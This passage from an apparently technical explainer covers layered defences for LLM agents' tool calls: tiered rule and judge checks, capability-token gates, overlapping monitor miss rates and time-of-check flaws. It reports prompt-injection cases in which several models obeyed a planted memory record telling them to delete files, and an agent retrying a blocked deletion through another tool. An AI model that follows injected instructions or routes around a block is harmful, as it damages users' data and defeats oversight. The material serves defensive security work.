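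| After retrieval | Lookup of stored results, permissions from the user's request, publisher cap, λ score | Remove or reorder candidates |
| After selection | Tiered check of the chosen tool and its arguments | Allow, hold or block the call |
| At execution | Permission gate, sandbox, network monitoring | Run, refuse or stop the call |

After retrieval, the layer should first determine what the request permits, then remove unsuitable tools, and only then apply the λ score and cut the list to its final length.

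*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a similar system for coding agents. It reviews a skill before first use, checks each call with rules and then with models, and inspects the results. It also compares new calls with effects it has already denied, since an agent may retry a blocked deletion through a different tool. On a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in otherwise legitimate tasks, attack success with GPT-5.4 fell from 39.55% to 2.61%, while task success barely changed, from 83.78% to 83.05%. On a second benchmark, attack success across five agents fell from 33.5–49.7% to 9.09–15.03%.

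### Which threats remain uncovered

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of an MCP system should stop each of 49 attacks. It assigns every attack a primary layer, the earliest point where a component has enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary layer that limits the damage if the primary layer fails. For a rug pull, the primary layer is the registry. The secondary layer is the host, the program that runs the agent, because the tool turns malicious only after approval.

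They then compared 13 existing defences with this list.

| Layer | Highest share of attacks covered by one defence |
|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | 100% |
| Tool server | 50% |
| Network connection | 50% |
| Language model | 44% |
| Host | 38% |
| Client software | 36% |

A verification layer runs mostly in the host, where even the best defence covers little more than a third of the attacks. The 50% figure for the network layer is misleadingly high, because ten of the 13 defences cover none of the attacks there. Those attacks include intercepting traffic between the agent and a server, which checking a tool's description cannot detect. To guard against interception, an operator needs encrypted connections that verify the server's identity. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also found only two defences that act directly on how the model chooses tools and arguments.

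The percentages describe what a defence is designed to address, not how often it works. For example, Cisco's scanner counts as covering tool poisoning in the study, but in King and colleagues' test, its offline rules flagged successful attacks no more often than other sessions.

### A check in three tiers

Running a judge model on every call would be slow, so many systems let cheap rules settle the clear cases. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, a different group from the VIGIL team, use three tiers after the model has proposed a call:

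| Tier | What it does | Approves | Passes on | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules | Scores the tool, arguments and file paths from 0 to 1 | Below 0.3 | From 0.3 to below 0.7 | 0.7 or above |
| 2. Judge | A model reads the call and the agent's recent steps | "Safe" (0.15) | "Uncertain" (0.55) | "Unsafe" (0.85) |
| 3. Cause | A model decides whether the user's intent or an injected instruction led to the call | "Legitimate" (0.2) | – | "Injection" (0.9) |

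The scores in the second and third tiers are fixed for each answer the model can give, so they are not estimated probabilities. A command to delete the system's root directory scores 0.95 in the first tier, so the rules block it without a model call. Before running these tiers, SafeHarness checks whether the agent has permission to use the tool, so it doesn't run a judge on forbidden calls.

The system becomes stricter after suspicious events. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions broke a rule, it sends every call to the judge. After a finding of "injection", it restores the last saved state and withdraws the most dangerous class of tools. The agent can regain those tools after five safe actions. Rollback can restore files, but it can't undo a sent email or a completed bank transfer.

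The SafeHarness paper reports tests on 200 tasks with simulated tools, both without an attack and under five kinds of attack. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode. "Answered" is the share of all runs, with or without an attack, that produced a meaningful response, including justified refusals.

| Agent design | Measure | No defence | Safety policy in the prompt | SafeHarness |
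|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Attack success | 49.2% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| | Utility under attack | 45.6% | 55.7% | 67.5% |
| | Answered | 95.3% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| Agent with a critic | Attack success | 39.4% | 29.2% | 20.2% |
| | Utility under attack | 48.1% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| | Answered | 86.5% | 91.8% | 77.9% |
| Agent that stores new skills | Attack success | 60.9% | 53.0% | 38.0% |
| | Utility under attack | 33.9% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
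| | Answered | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

Across both reasoning modes, SafeHarness cut attack success by about 42% on average. But a safety policy in the prompt achieved around half of that reduction in the first two designs, and in the second it also left the agent more useful under attack. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop in answered tasks there to blocked unsafe actions. However, the share of tasks answered also fell from 81.5% to 69.5% when there was no attack, so some of the loss probably comes from blocking safe actions.

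"Attack success" is also a misleading name for the first measure. In every attack condition, attack success and utility under attack add up to the share of tasks answered, so the study apparently counted any unsafe behaviour as a successful attack. Many of the tasks are dangerous in themselves, and even without an attack, the undefended single agent acted unsafely in 47.7% of the tasks it answered.

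The first tier's approvals are the weakest part of this design. A call that scores below 0.3 normally never reaches a model, so the later tiers can't catch attacks that the rules miss. The rules could miss many. In *MCP-Guard* (2025), another three-stage system, the rule stage took 1.79 milliseconds and 97.67% of its alarms were correct, but it found only 38.89% of attacks. Such rules are therefore a good basis for blocking calls but a poor one for approving them.

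Approval is safer when it depends on a short list of harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a list for its coding agent. File reads, searches and edits inside the user's project run without a model check. Opening a web page is not on the list, which closes the gap that most of the successful attacks on AgenTRIM used.

### What the tiers cost

Let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be the cost of running each tier once. Every call pays for the first tier. If a share $p_2$ of all calls reaches the second tier and a share $p_3$ of all calls reaches the third, the expected cost per call is

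$$C = c_1 + p_2c_2 + p_3c_3.$$

$p_3$ is a share of all calls, not just of those that reached the second tier. If 15% of calls reach the judge and it passes 13.3% of them on, $p_3$ is 0.15 × 0.133 ≈ 0.02.

Suppose the tiers take 2, 800 and 3,000 milliseconds. These numbers are invented, as are the shares. The average delay is then

$$C = 2 + 0.15 \times 800 + 0.02 \times 3000 = 182 \text{ ms}.$$

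Making the rules twice as fast would save one millisecond, while halving both shares would save 90 milliseconds. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about systems that send hard questions to larger models, where the escalation rate usually matters more than the price of the first check. The shares depend on the thresholds, and *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) points out that each operator has to set these for its own classifier.

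In this example, 85% of calls wait 2 milliseconds, but 2% wait 3.8 seconds, far longer than the average. An agent that makes ten calls has an 18% chance of at least one such wait if the calls are independent. An attack can also raise the average. If suspicious activity sends every call to the judge, and the judge still passes on 13.3% of them, the average delay rises to about 1,200 milliseconds per call.

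Measurements show a similar pattern. ClawSentry ran 13.8% as many model-based reviews as rule checks, and the slowest tier accounted for 1.37%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed safety checks for robots. Plain rules added almost no time per task, checks by a small specialised model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and systems built on extended reasoning or debate between models took 7.59 to 22.81 seconds. AgenTRIM and Tool-Guard also slow an agent down because they call models throughout a task.

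### When miss rates multiply

Suppose a tool gets through only if every check misses it. If two checks miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of hostile tools, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(M_1, M_2),$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if check $i$ misses a tool and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance is zero when the checks fail independently, and only then do the miss rates simply multiply. It is positive when the same tools tend to fool both.

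In a hypothetical set of 1,000 hostile tools, 800 have obviously manipulative descriptions and 200 have plain ones. Each text check misses 5% of the manipulative group and 80% of the plain group, or 20% overall. A behaviour test misses 20% of each group, because it doesn't depend on the wording. Within each group, the checks fail independently.

| Checks | Obvious tools missed | Plain tools missed | Total missed | If all failures were independent |
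|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text check | 40 | 160 | 20% | 20% |
| Two text checks | 2 | 128 | 13% | 4% |
| Three text checks | 0.1 | 102.4 | 10% | 0.8% |
| Two text checks and a behaviour test | 0.4 | 25.6 | 2.6% | 0.8% |

The third text check adds little because the tools that got past the first two are nearly all plainly worded. The behaviour test is no more accurate on its own, but it removes four fifths of the tools that remain.

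Real detectors overlap in the same way. If the six code detectors in Hu and colleagues' study failed independently, all six would be expected to miss the same 2% of cases, but they missed 8%.

Human review overlaps with automated checks too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command to approve. The testers blocked 143 of the commands and the automated check blocked 937. The published counts show that the testers caught 14.6% of the commands the automated check caught, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

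An operator can reduce this overlap by giving checks different evidence. Claude Code's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs or the agent's explanations. An instruction planted in a tool's output therefore can't mislead the check directly, even if it misleads the agent. But the check also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up. SafeHarness uses GPT-4o-mini for its second and third tiers and also to grade the final results. A call that fools those tiers may also fool the grader, which would make the defence look better than it is.

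Miss rates multiply only if each check can block a call on its own. In Claude Code, a fast first stage flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage reviews only those, so the system blocks an action only if both flag it. Anthropic found that adding the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real dangerous actions. If either stage could have blocked an action alone, misses could not have risen above 6.6%, but false alarms would have stayed at 8.5% or more.

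### Advice and enforcement

A rule in the model's prompt cannot prevent the model from making a forbidden call. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested a gate outside the model. The agent managed files, and an attacker had planted a forged memory record telling it to delete them.

GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it. The program that runs the tools required a capability token, which is a short-lived signed permission for a particular action on a particular target. No token existed for this deletion, so the program blocked every attempt. When the deletion was authorised, it went through in 97.5% to 98.2% of trials for the three models that had attempted it.

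The zero follows from the gate's design and would be the same for any model. The attempt rates are less general because they come from a single attack wording. Across 50 varied prompts and 29 models, the agent tried to delete something in 20.2% of trials on average.

Prompt-based resistance also depended on how the request was worded. GPT-5.5 refused every request that carried conspicuous false signs of authority, but it obeyed 84% of the time when the same kind of request was written as a calm note about routine maintenance.

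Leong then ran the gate on real directories in a sandbox. The models made 83 attempts to delete files outside the area their token covered, and the gate stopped all of them. The gate's protection depends on several assumptions:

- **Every route to a tool passes through the gate.** Gemini 2.5 Pro three times called a code-execution tool that the gate did not recognise as high-risk. The sandbox ran nothing, but a real system might have.
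- **The signing key stays secret.** Anyone who has it can write valid tokens.
- **The gate and the tool interpret the arguments alike.** In 34 of the 83 attempts, the path looked permitted but was a link to a forbidden folder. The gate caught these because it followed the links first, while a simple comparison of the path's text would have allowed them all.
- **The tool does only what the call describes.** A token for one payment wouldn't stop express_bill_pay from also sending its hidden fee.

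A gate also cannot detect when a permitted action is one the user doesn't want. When malicious content included an instruction to delete something within the token's scope, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. Narrow tokens limit this damage. SafeHarness's default tokens allow up to 50 uses of a tool within ten minutes, which is far too many for payments. A payment token should cover one payment of a fixed amount to a fixed recipient.

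### The gap between checking and running

A correct check can be out of date by the time the tool runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The customer might approve a payment of $240 to clear a card, then make another purchase before the agent pays. Or a publisher might change pay_balance after the layer has checked the candidate list.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) studied such flaws in LLM agents and proposed three measures: rewriting prompts, watching for risky pairs of tool calls, and merging each pair into one tool. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, the three measures together lowered the share of flawed runs from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. The review also describes the same problem in ten browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

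An operator can largely close the gap for tool definitions and arguments by putting a hash of both in the token. The gate recomputes the hash immediately before running the call and refuses to run it if the hash has changed. The tool must check outside facts, such as the card balance. The bank's server can compare the balance with the approved amount and make the payment in one indivisible operation. Like hash pinning, these methods don't detect changes to a remote tool's code.

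### When a check fails or nothing passes

If a judge model times out, the layer can fail open, letting the call run, or fail closed, stopping it. Failing open gives attackers a reason to cause timeouts, for example with very large arguments. Failing closed usually causes little disruption. If 15% of calls reach the judge and 1% of those time out, the layer stops about one call in 670. A reasonable policy is to retry once, then hold the call for the user, or block it if no user is available.

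Claude Code works roughly this way. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, a session starts with manual approval if the automated check isn't available. When the check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over, or the session ends if there is no user. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar limit, after which its system blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

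Handing decisions to a person works only if it happens rarely. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If no candidate passes, the right response depends on the reason, but the layer should never relax the checks to fill the list. The agent can reword its query if the search found nothing, and try again later if a check was unavailable. If the checks rejected every tool, the layer can turn once to a vetted library, as with a flooded list, and then tell the user.

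### The whole path for one request

The pseudocode below handles the bank customer's question. The first step uses only the request and permits reading account data, so the filter removes the three tools that change the customer's finances and leaves balance_lookup, list_transactions and rewards_info for the selector. The rules should give a balance lookup a low score, so the tiered check will probably approve it without calling a judge. A request to pay would permit pay_balance, but the customer would also have to confirm the amount and recipient before the token is issued.

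```
request = "What do I owe on my card?"
allowed = permissions_from(request)        # read account data only

pool = retrieve(request, limit = 100)
pool = tools in pool where
         admission result is "passed"
         and hash(definition) == approved hash
         and operation is in allowed
pool  = cap_per_publisher(pool, 2, exempt = bank)
shown = top 3 of pool by (relevance - 0.1 * risk)
if shown is empty:
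    stop and tell the user why

repeat up to 3 times:
    call = selector(request, shown)        # balance_lookup
    if call is none:
        stop and tell the user why
    verdict = tiered_check(request, call, timeout = 5 s)
    if verdict is "timeout":
        stop and tell the user why
    if verdict is "allow":
        token = sign(hash(definition, arguments),
                     uses = 1, expires = 30 s)
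        return gate.run(call, token)       # rechecks, then runs
    give the selector the reason for the block

stop and tell the user why
```
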